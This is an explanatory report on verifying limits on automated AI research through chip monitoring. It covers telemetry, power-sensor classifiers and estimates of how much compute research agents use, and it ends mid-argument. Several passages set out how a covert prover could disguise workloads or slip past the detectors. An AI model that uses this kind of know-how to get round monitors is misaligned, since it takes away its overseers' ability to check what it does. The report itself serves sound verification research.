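# Why automated AI research running on inference compute is hard to verify by monitoring chips

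## What compute-based verification looks for

Compute verification means checking how someone else uses AI chips. The owner of the chips makes a claim about their use, for instance that it has carried out no forbidden training run. Another party, which has no reason to trust the claim, tests it by measuring the chips, the networks between them and the total capacity of the data centres that hold them. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for international agreements, since a government will rarely accept a limit on its own AI work unless it can see that its rivals keep to the same limit.

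The early designs targeted the training of large models. Automated AI research, meaning AI research and development done mostly or entirely by running copies of a model, is a different kind of target because those copies run on the same hardware that serves paying customers and use it in much the same way.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input into output. Training is computation that changes the weights. The developer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, calculates how each weight should change to reduce it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The weights of a large model don't fit in one chip's memory, so they are spread across many chips, which normally have to exchange large amounts of data at every training step.

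Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. The model processes a request as a series of tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word, and generates its answer one token at a time. Chips that share a model also exchange data during inference, but they need far less bandwidth between them than they do during training.

The literature calls the party whose computing is being checked the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. A government may be the verifier and a company the prover, or both may be states. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also considers agreements under which every state is both prover and verifier, showing its own compliance while checking everyone else's. A prover is therefore not necessarily a suspect, and an honest one wants the verifier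 to succeed, provided its secrets stay safe.

### Why the chips

Developing AI takes data, algorithms and chips. Anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them, but chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues build verification around chips mainly because a physical asset is easier to control than the other two inputs. It also helps that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer. The buyers were mostly data-centre operators, because the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling. With production and ownership this concentrated, it is at least conceivable to keep a register of who owns the chips.

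Those supply-chain observations come from Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the first full statement of the case for verification through compute. (Chinchilla was a 2022 language model.) The paper is now a historical document, but it is still useful because its premise is explicit. The premise is that the most capable models, and so the most dangerous, come from very large training runs, which occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A verifier who monitors the large pools of chips should therefore be able to catch a forbidden run. Shavit based this approach on nuclear safeguards. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, yet international inspectors have monitored how such centrifuges are used for decades.

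The proposed system works in three places. On the chip, built-in software saves a copy of the weights in memory at random times and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. At the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and the verifier re-runs parts of it to confirm that it leads to the recorded hash. In the supply chain, governments track chips from the factory onward so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Inspectors then need to examine only a random sample of chips.

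How large a sample follows from a short calculation. Let a forbidden run take H arithmetic operations over T days, on chips that each perform a operations a day, and let the prover own C chips. The run needs at least H/(aT) of them, so a chip picked at random took part with probability H/(aTC). If a chip saves f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saved at least one in a monitoring period of m days is 1 − e^(−fm). Multiply the two to get q, the chance that one inspected chip gives the run away. To catch the run with probability p, the verifier must then inspect in each period

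s ≥ (m/T) · log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) chips.

Shavit calculates how many inspections this would take for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, assuming that every chip runs at its full rated speed and saves a snapshot every ten days. A run of about 10^25 operations would keep 314 H100s busy for a year. If the prover owns 100,000 of them, 771 inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would need only ten chips for a year, and the number of inspections rises to about 24,300. With a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips, monitoring for the larger run would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

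The method therefore takes little effort to apply to large runs and much more to apply to small ones, so it depends on the dangerous activity being a large run. Shavit's paper acknowledges this, describing "intense disagreement" in the field over how long large-scale training would remain necessary for the most advanced models. It also concedes that once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware, so it focuses on how dangerous models are created and leaves their use to other laws.

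In 2023 it was sensible to draw the line there, because running a model came after development had finished. In automated research, the output of a running model becomes an input to the next one. Harack and colleagues already allow for large AI projects that use a great deal of inference on an existing model without producing a new large model, and later designs, such as the six-layer framework of Baker and colleagues, cover deployment as well as training. Large training runs still happen, and a ban on them would still need something like Shavit's scheme, but that scheme would miss much of the work that leads up to them.

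### Type of computation and purpose

Discussions of compute verification often conflate the type of workload (whether a chip is training a model or running one) with its purpose (whom the running model serves, and what for).

Suppose a developer has a coding model loaded on a server. A programmer at a bank asks it to find out why a payments program keeps running out of memory. A minute later, the same server receives a request from a research agent, a running copy of the model that plans, codes, launches experiments and reads their results. The agent needs help with a training script for an experimental model, which also keeps running out of memory. In both cases, the server reads thousands of tokens of instructions and code, then writes a correction.

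A perfect detector of workload type would correctly classify both requests as inference. Shavit's snapshots, taken from the same chip during each request, would have identical fingerprints, both matching a model that the developer has declared and may lawfully run. Shavit regarded inference as a particularly straightforward case because the verifier can check the weights in memory much as it would for a training run. This check identifies which model was running, but not whose problem it was solving.

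The two requests differ in their wording, the account that sent them, and where the answer ends up. A verifier limited to chips and networks sees none of these directly. It can detect the differences only if they affect things it can measure, such as how long the requests are, when they arrive or how much data moves.

Knowing that chips are being used for training does not establish the purpose of that training. A developer might be adapting a model for a customer or testing a research idea on a small scale. Shavit describes a similar problem, in which training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. To determine purpose, Shavit's scheme goes beyond what the hardware shows and has the prover submit the code and data themselves, inside a sealed cluster of chips that both sides trust.

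Internal research use is inference that a developer runs for its own AI research, while customer serving is inference that the developer or its cloud partner runs for outside users. Harack and colleagues rule out agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, because a verifier can only check claims with observable consequences. But much of the difference between these two uses is observable in principle, including who sent a request and where the answer went. These facts lie mostly in the developer's own records, however, and the two uses can be hard to separate. An outside customer may also be doing AI research, and a developer could route its own agents through what looks like a customer's account.

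The issue has become pressing because people now talk about limiting automated AI research itself. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wanted the option to slow down because they believed no company or country would do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

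OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, according to Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A year earlier, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from Western and Chinese institutions, had already addressed the risks of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would require incident reports on internal models, including any that had shown, unprompted, that they could automate AI research. One deterrence proposal would make automated research a red line between states.

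The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, responded to the letter with a policy proposal that shows how hard such limits would be to verify. IFP interprets "pacing" as a shift of resources. Once automated research crosses an agreed threshold of risk, developers would have incentives to move computing power and staff away from the riskiest research, either to safety work or to inference and new applications for the wider public. A developer that broke a promise to make this shift would keep using its chips to run inference for research agents. Had it kept the promise, many of the same chips would be running inference for customers instead. A monitor that only distinguishes training from inference could give the same reading in both cases.

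Outsiders currently have little evidence to check such a promise against. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that outside evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, which it describes as patchy. Technical work on AI verification is also young, and by what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world do it.

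### What counts as a useful signal

A signal here is anything a verifier can measure, such as the power a chip draws, the bytes passing through a cable, or the number of chips that no declared job accounts for. A useful signal must differ between internal research use and customer serving, even when the prover tries to hide the difference.

Verification has to account for hiding because of the kind of opponent it faces. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography to describe a prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover cooperates with inspectors, learns what they measure, and adjusts. IFP expects much the same of real agreements, in which both sides would have strong incentives to defect and to tamper with the equipment.

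Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of research workloads involve very long sessions but only 20 per cent of customer workloads do. A verifier who starts with even odds and observes long sessions should now think research four times as likely as customer serving. If the prover learns of this test, it can split its agents' work into shorter sessions until only 20 per cent of research workloads have long ones. Or it can leave the agents' work unchanged and sell a product that gives customers long sessions, until the customer rate matches the research rate. Once the two rates are equal, observing long sessions leaves the verifier's odds unchanged.

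Disguising the research can take a lot of resources, though, and a signal that is this hard to fake still has some value. If hiding the research meant wasting half the chips, the verifier would have slowed it down without detecting it. Shavit applies a similar test to forged training records, aiming to make forgery as expensive as possible because a determined state might willingly pay double the price of the original run to avoid getting caught.

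A program that correctly classifies 99% of workloads in an experiment has met only half of the standard if nobody tried to disguise those workloads. The experiment doesn't show whether the program would also work on disguised ones.

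## How AI research agents use chips

A research agent consists of two programs that run in turn, a language model and an ordinary program often called a harness. The harness sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands in the model's answer and returns the results. Of the two, only the model needs an AI chip. The experiments an agent starts usually need AI chips too, but they run as separate jobs.

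*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Agents could take part in all four, and following a single task shows which hardware each part uses.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a small model learns faster when its training examples are ordered from easy to hard. The harness collects the request, the relevant code and notes on earlier experiments, perhaps 25,000 tokens in all, and sends them to a server that runs the language model.

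The server then runs ordinary inference. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, describes its two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results in the "KV cache" so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights and the cache from memory at each step. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed usually limits decode.

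Epoch's worked example is Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. Reading them all to produce one token for one agent would be very wasteful, so the server batches many requests together and uses each read of the weights for all of them. In Epoch's simplified calculation, with inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the gains from batching run out at about 870 simultaneous requests per rack. If a developer serves agents and customers from the same machines, the same batch can contain requests from both, and a chip processing that batch is doing research and serving customers at the same time.

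The model's answer contains a command, say to search the code for the part that loads training examples. The harness runs the search on an ordinary processor, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the server. The agent may go through dozens of these rounds, opening files, editing them and running tests. While the processor runs this agent's command, the AI chips process other requests.

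Once the agent has a working script, it submits the experiment to a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Another group of chips then trains the small model twice, once on sorted examples and once on shuffled ones. This is training, though only the small model's weights change. While the runs are in progress, the agent may write nothing, check the logs every few minutes, or start on something else.

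When training ends, the cluster tests both versions on a set of questions. This testing is also inference, but by the small models, and it counts as experiment compute. The agent then reads the scores, draws a graph using an ordinary processor, and either reports to the researcher or submits another run.

One agent can also start others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The chips process each additional agent as another series of requests with its own stored context, and several of these agents can work while the first one waits.

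Much of this activity is writing code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the tokens used by the company's researchers' coding agents into six phases of work, from deciding what to pursue to communicating findings. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of what agents wrote. A software company's agents would also spend much of their time writing code, fixing faults and monitoring jobs.

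### What developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much they use agents internally. All of these figures are self-reported.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. It also said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the rating comes from a six-level scale that Epoch developed. At the "leads" level, the AI can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while a human supervises. At the level below, "collaborates", it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at one of these two levels, and none of the areas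 it measured had reached full autonomy.

The 26 per cent is a share of work and can't be converted into a number of chips. A task might move up a level because a researcher has stopped checking each step, even though the agent uses as many tokens as before. The rating is also rough. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based it on internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements lack a standard method and that using AI to evaluate work that AI produced is risky.

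The number of agents is more useful for estimating chip use, but it covers only one platform. An agent waiting for an experiment may also count the same as one writing code.

According to OpenAI's measurements, by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Across the organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. This is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for every person at work. Until June, total agent runtime had been lower than total human working time.

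Nearly all of this growth is recent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's spending rising from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. His best guess is that spending jumped because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. An October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch estimated this rate by fitting curves that allow the growth rate to change partway through. Spending is an imperfect measure of chip use because switching to a more expensive model raises spending even if the agents write no more than before.

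### Where agents fall in estimates of compute use

Whether 30,000 agents is a lot depends on the size of the chip fleet they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, counting other chips as Nvidia H100s in proportion to their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

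| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These intervals are wide because developers rarely say which chips they have. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, though, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the number of chips from that figure, using the power draw of each Nvidia model and the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. All the estimates are for available capacity, and Epoch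 doesn't model how much of it is idle.

Much less is known about how developers divide their fleets between research and customers. Epoch gives an overall split for only one of the five, OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for inference for its products. Research had a higher share the year before. The research half in 2025 came to roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, but Epoch gives no exact share. For Google, Epoch cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that about 40 per cent of the whole company's compute went to DeepMind's training. Epoch adds that this is hard to reconcile with Google's own account of its cloud business.

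Final training runs use the smaller part of AI developers' research and development compute. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and it has found the same pattern at other developers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* makes the stronger claim that experiments used most of OpenAI's total compute in 2024, more than final training runs and customer inference combined.

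Agents don't fit neatly into this division. Epoch contrasts research and development, which includes training, with inference that serves a company's products. Internal research use is inference, but it serves no product, so its purpose makes it research. Anyone who reads "R&D" as "training" will therefore misclassify it. If OpenAI moved 50,000 chips from experimental training runs to research agents, its research total would stay the same, but a monitor that sorted chips by type of computation would record 50,000 more doing inference.

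Compute used to serve customers is also hard to define, because cloud companies run these models for their own customers too. Epoch estimates that such use made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and counts it in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, which might have increased it by as much as a quarter. A developer may have no operational control over chips like these, in which case it couldn't switch them to research.

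A developer can quickly move the chips it controls from one job to another. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI analysed its workloads for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. In those workloads, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use hardly changed even though the restriction had forced a large change in what the chips were doing.

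Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they distribute compute, as one measure of how far AI research has been automated, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of it. Anthropic seems to keep at least some records of this kind. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the company's research compute and about 12 per cent of its compute for AI-driven research. Anthropic must have had some way of identifying the compute for AI-driven research to calculate the second figure, but that figure doesn't show how much compute AI-driven research received in total.

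### How many chips 30,000 agents need

Without such a total, the number of chips has to be calculated. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents writes an assumed 100 tokens a second without a break, together they need 3 million tokens a second. Dividing this by the number of tokens one chip can produce each second gives the number of chips.

The table below does this for three speeds. It treats each chip as a GB200, which Epoch counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and compares the result with the median estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

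| Tokens per second per chip | Chips needed | H100-equivalents | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | about 760 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | about 7,600 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 15,000 | about 38,000 | 3.2% |

Even at the slowest of these speeds, the agents would use about one chip in thirty. If the fleet were as small as the low end of Epoch's interval, they would use 4.5 per cent of it.

The speeds are plausible for a model like Kimi K2.6. Epoch calculated how fast the hardware could run K2.6 in theory, then corrected the result using 111 benchmark runs of its close predecessor, Kimi K2.5. It estimated that a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second for 8,000-token inputs, or about 5,600 per chip. Epoch also estimated totals for the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, including for longer inputs. The GB300 is somewhat faster than the GB200. Dividing these totals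 by the number of chips gives about 5,900 tokens a second per chip for 8,000-token inputs, 1,800 for 25,000 and 150 for 128,000.

Input length matters so much because each answer in these examples is only 1,000 tokens long. With a 128,000-token input, the chips process 128 input tokens for each token they write, and the work of relating tokens to one another grows faster than the number of tokens. At 150 tokens a second per chip, the 30,000 agents would need about 20,000 chips, or 4.3 per cent of the fleet. This estimate is probably too high for long sessions, because each new request from an agent repeats most of the previous one, and a server that has kept the earlier cache only needs to process the new tokens.

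Agents need even fewer chips when they spend time waiting for tools and experiments. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August. If 30,000 agents were running all month and the billion includes most of their decisions, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. An agent writing constantly at the assumed speed would produce 8,000 tokens in that time. That seems a lot for one decision, so the agents were probably waiting for part of the time.

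A heavily used group of coding agents gives a second way to estimate the load. Daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran 100 copies of the company's coding agent, Codex, for 30 days to maintain an open-source program. They used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests. On average, each agent sent a request every 34 seconds, and each request involved about 79,000 tokens. That is 2,300 tokens a second per agent, far more than an agent could have written, so most of them must have been text that the agents read.

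If 30,000 research agents sent requests at the same rate, they would send about 880 a second. If they wrote 1,000 tokens each time, Epoch's figures for 25,000-token and 128,000-token inputs imply that this would take between 500 and 6,000 chips. The upper figure is only 1.3 per cent of Anthropic's fleet. Steinberger's agents were reviewing code and fixing bugs rather than doing AI research, but research agents should, if anything, spend more time waiting, because training runs take longer than software tests.

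OpenAI's spending figures suggest a similar scale. If the top tenth of its research staff each use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. That comes to $940,000 a day for every thousand researchers. GB200s rented for about $3.30 an hour in August 2025, according to a survey that Epoch cites, so this would rent about 12,000 of them around the clock, or 1.7 per cent of OpenAI's fleet. The true number of chips could be lower, because API prices normally include a profit margin and rents have risen since August 2025. It could also be higher, because $940 is only the minimum average.

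AI monitoring and larger models could both raise the share. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor their agents, and OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored, according to The Rundown AI, which would turn 15,000 chips into 18,000. The size of the model matters much more. Anthropic doesn't publish the design of Claude, and Epoch warns that closed models may differ from Kimi K2.6. If Claude took five times as much computing per token, agents that never pause and reread 128,000 tokens for every answer would need 100,000 chips instead of 20,000, or over a fifth of the fleet. At the request rate of Steinberger's agents, the same model would need at most about 30,000 chips, or 6 per cent. A small share is therefore likely in August 2026, but it isn't certain.

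Comparing agents in August 2026 with a fleet from December 2025 also overstates their share. In the first half of 2026, Amazon added about 200,000 H100-equivalents to a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 more. Those additions alone would cut the share of the 15,000 chips from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent. Each chip is also producing more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. This difference is a reason to treat the percentages here as rough, since H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and an agent's speed depends heavily on memory.

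Before either company published these figures, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. It expected the copies to use 6 per cent of the company's compute, after large gains in efficiency, and the experiments to use 35 per cent. In the easy-to-hard example, too, the two training runs could easily use hundreds of times as much chip time as the agent that set them up.

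A verifier could miss a share of 1 to 3 per cent, because it could be within the error of any attempt to account for the whole fleet. The share may also grow. If agents used 3 per cent of a fleet's chips and their use doubled every month, as spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently done, they would fill half the fleet in about five months, even if the fleet quadrupled every year. Growth at that rate can't last long, because the agents would soon be taking chips from customers and from their own experiments.

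## What measurements on a chip can show

If research agents use only a few per cent of a developer's chips, a verifier would like to know which ones. It could try to find out using telemetry, which is measurements taken from the chips while they work. Telemetry can show with good accuracy that a chip is training a model. It can also show something about how a chip is running inference, such as whether it is mostly reading or mostly writing text, but not who asked for the text or why.

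### What a verifier can read

Nvidia's chips report on their own operation through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of NVML's counters once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip. The counters cover power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, the amount of memory in use, data traffic to and from the host computer, and two kinds of utilisation. These are the share of time the chip was running any program and the share of time it was reading or writing memory. A chip can therefore report 100 per cent utilisation while most of its arithmetic units are idle.

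Companies that rent out chips already hold some of this information. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell what type of workload a customer is running and how much computing it uses. To verify anything more detailed, such as which data went into a training run, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

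The counters' readings reach the verifier through software that the prover may control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this weakness in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cables and recording the current about ten million times a second. A verifier could own such a sensor, but would need access to the data centre to install and guard it. The sensor also gives only one signal, while the counters give nine.

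A verifier can also test a chip by timing its work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random value, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, then checks the answer and how long it took. Some puzzles need many calculations done in parallel, others need many done one after another, and others need large matrix multiplications like those in AI models. Another test checks whether data is in the chip's own memory. If the promised rate of solving puzzles is at least λ, the average time per puzzle over many rounds should be no more than 1/λ.

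A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with other work or that its owner had passed the puzzle to another machine, but it doesn't show what the other work was. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators of use, not proofs, and don't try to distinguish training from inference.

### Why training looks different

A model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process one token and about 6N to train on one. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a coding model, derives both figures. In a forward pass, which turns input into output, the chip multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the result to a running total, so each weight takes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if the weights changed. This requires one set of results for the weights and another for the inputs. Each set takes about 2N operations,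 which brings the total to about 6N.

A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token for inference and 420 billion for training. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.

The 2N rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another. In a forward pass, that work adds about 2 × (number of layers) × (length of the text in tokens) × (width) operations per token, where the width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. The addition is small while the text is much shorter than twelve times the width. For a width of 8,192, it equals 2N at about 98,000 tokens. Steinberger's coding agents averaged 79,000 tokens per request, so for a model of that width the rule could leave out nearly half the work of processing such a request from scratch.

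Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running inference on them. The verifier can't use this ratio alone to tell training from inference, because it doesn't know the number of tokens. For example, a chip doing 600 trillion operations a second with the 70-billion-weight model could be training on about 1,400 tokens a second or reading about 4,300 tokens of short prompts a second.

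The pattern of the current over time is more useful. Each training step ends with an optimizer update, in which the chip changes the model's weights after the forward and backward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update does most to make training recognisable. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which would leave the arithmetic units with less to do and change the current in a characteristic way. This pattern repeats with every step, whereas inference has no backward pass or update. Their classifier does not use the overall level of the current and relies mainly on its rhythms.

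### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference doesn't have a single signature. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed usually limits decode. This is because each time the chip reads a weight from memory, it can use that weight for thousands of tokens in prefill, but for only one token per request in decode.

*Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia's H200, which can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second and has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It can therefore do about 400 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, or about 200 without a hardware shortcut for weights that are zero. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, or one per byte. When the chip decodes a single request, its arithmetic units are therefore busy less than 1 per cent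 of the time. When it processes a 4,000-token prompt, each byte requires 4,000 operations, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Batching narrows the gap, but each request has its own KV cache, which a chip can't normally use for another request. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that memory speed therefore still limits the part of decode that uses the cache, however large the batch.

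The caches also take up memory. For a model with 32 billion weights, Arif and colleagues put the cache at about 262 kilobytes per token. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 64 of the H200's 141 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 290 requests of 1,000 tokens or 29 of 10,000. Longer sessions mean smaller batches, which change the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic. The memory counter may not show any difference, though, if the serving program reserves all the space when it starts.

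The developer's choice of serving system also affects what each chip shows. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that prefill and decode often run on different servers. One group of chips reads the prompts and passes the caches to another group, which writes the answers. Other systems cut long prompts into pieces and process them alongside requests already in decode, so the readings from one chip mix the two phases. A verifier might learn from telemetry which system a developer uses, but either can serve both customers and research agents.

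### How well classifiers recognise training

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a program could recognise training from the nine counters alone. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, using about 117 hours of chip time. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. They divided the readings into 30-second windows and gave them to a random forest, a program in which many decision trees vote on the answer. They built the forest from some of the runs and tested it on the others.

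The random forest classified 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows and raised a false alarm on 3.1 per cent of the rest. It also transferred well to new hardware: when Rahman and Tajdari withheld one model of chip and trained the forest on the other eight, its accuracy on the withheld model was always above 99 per cent.

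A false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent is still high for a large fleet. If one chip in a hundred were training, the same error rates would produce about three false alarms for every true one. The verifier would need further evidence, such as repeated alarms from the same chips, before accusing anyone.

Gargiulo and Kulp obtained a similar result with their current sensor. They made 930 five-second recordings of one H200, covering 17 open language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. In both studies, detection rates fell when the prover worked against the classifier. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that classifying chips by power consumption would probably be difficult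 if the prover was a well-resourced state, though temporary access to the prover's code would help.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that needs no examples of training. The prover declares what a chip will run, the verifier records the chip's current during that work, and the detector flags any later current that looks different. The test used an H200 and a very small model of 168 million weights, and the declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained hidden training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of continuously monitoring declared work. The test covered only one chip, and nobody adapted the disguises for the hidden training to this detector.

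An alarm from this system means only that the work was undeclared. That would help catch a prover that broke a promise to run only inference on a certain model. A research agent that uses the same model in the same way wouldn't trigger an alarm, because its requests would be part of the declared work.

One of Kimpson's side results bears more directly on inference. A version of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifier that they had trained to resist disguise labelled every window of Kimpson's prefill as training, while their original version did so for only 2.4 per cent. Ma and Patterson's account of prefill suggests why, since prefill, like training, processes all the tokens of a text at once. The classifier could therefore mistake the processing of long prompts for training, whether the chips were running agents or handling long documents for customers.

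Kimpson recorded decode twice under the same procedure, two days apart. A detector based on a few minutes of either recording flagged 22 per cent of the other. Recording over several days made the detector much more stable, but the comparison shows how much the readings can vary when the work hasn't changed. That variation could easily hide a small difference between research and serving customers.

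Power readings can also give an estimate of how much computing a chip did, whatever kind of computing it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this estimate is loose because the energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the values involved and where the chip stores them. A few operations that use a lot of energy can therefore draw as much power as many operations that use little.

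Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips give an upper bound on the hidden work that a meter could miss. With power readings alone, the bound was 116 per cent of the most the machine could do in its declared number format. With the tightest restrictions considered, it fell to 5.9 per cent. Anthropic's research agents probably used 1 to 3 per cent of its fleet in August 2026, so even the tightest bound would not rule out hiding all of their work.

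### Why the readings don't depend on purpose

Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as "content-agnostic" and consider this an advantage, since a developer can share the readings without exposing its data or model. But this property is also the main obstacle for a verifier trying to detect automated research.

Before a language model processes a text, software replaces each token with a number, which the chip uses to look up a list of values. The chip then runs these values through the same sequence of calculations whether the text describes a bank's payments program or a training script. The amount of arithmetic and memory traffic depends on the model, the number of requests in the batch, their lengths and when they arrive, not on what the tokens mean.

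The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Let C stand for those conditions, R for the readings and P for the purpose. If purpose affects the readings only through the conditions, then

Pr(R | C, P) = Pr(R | C).

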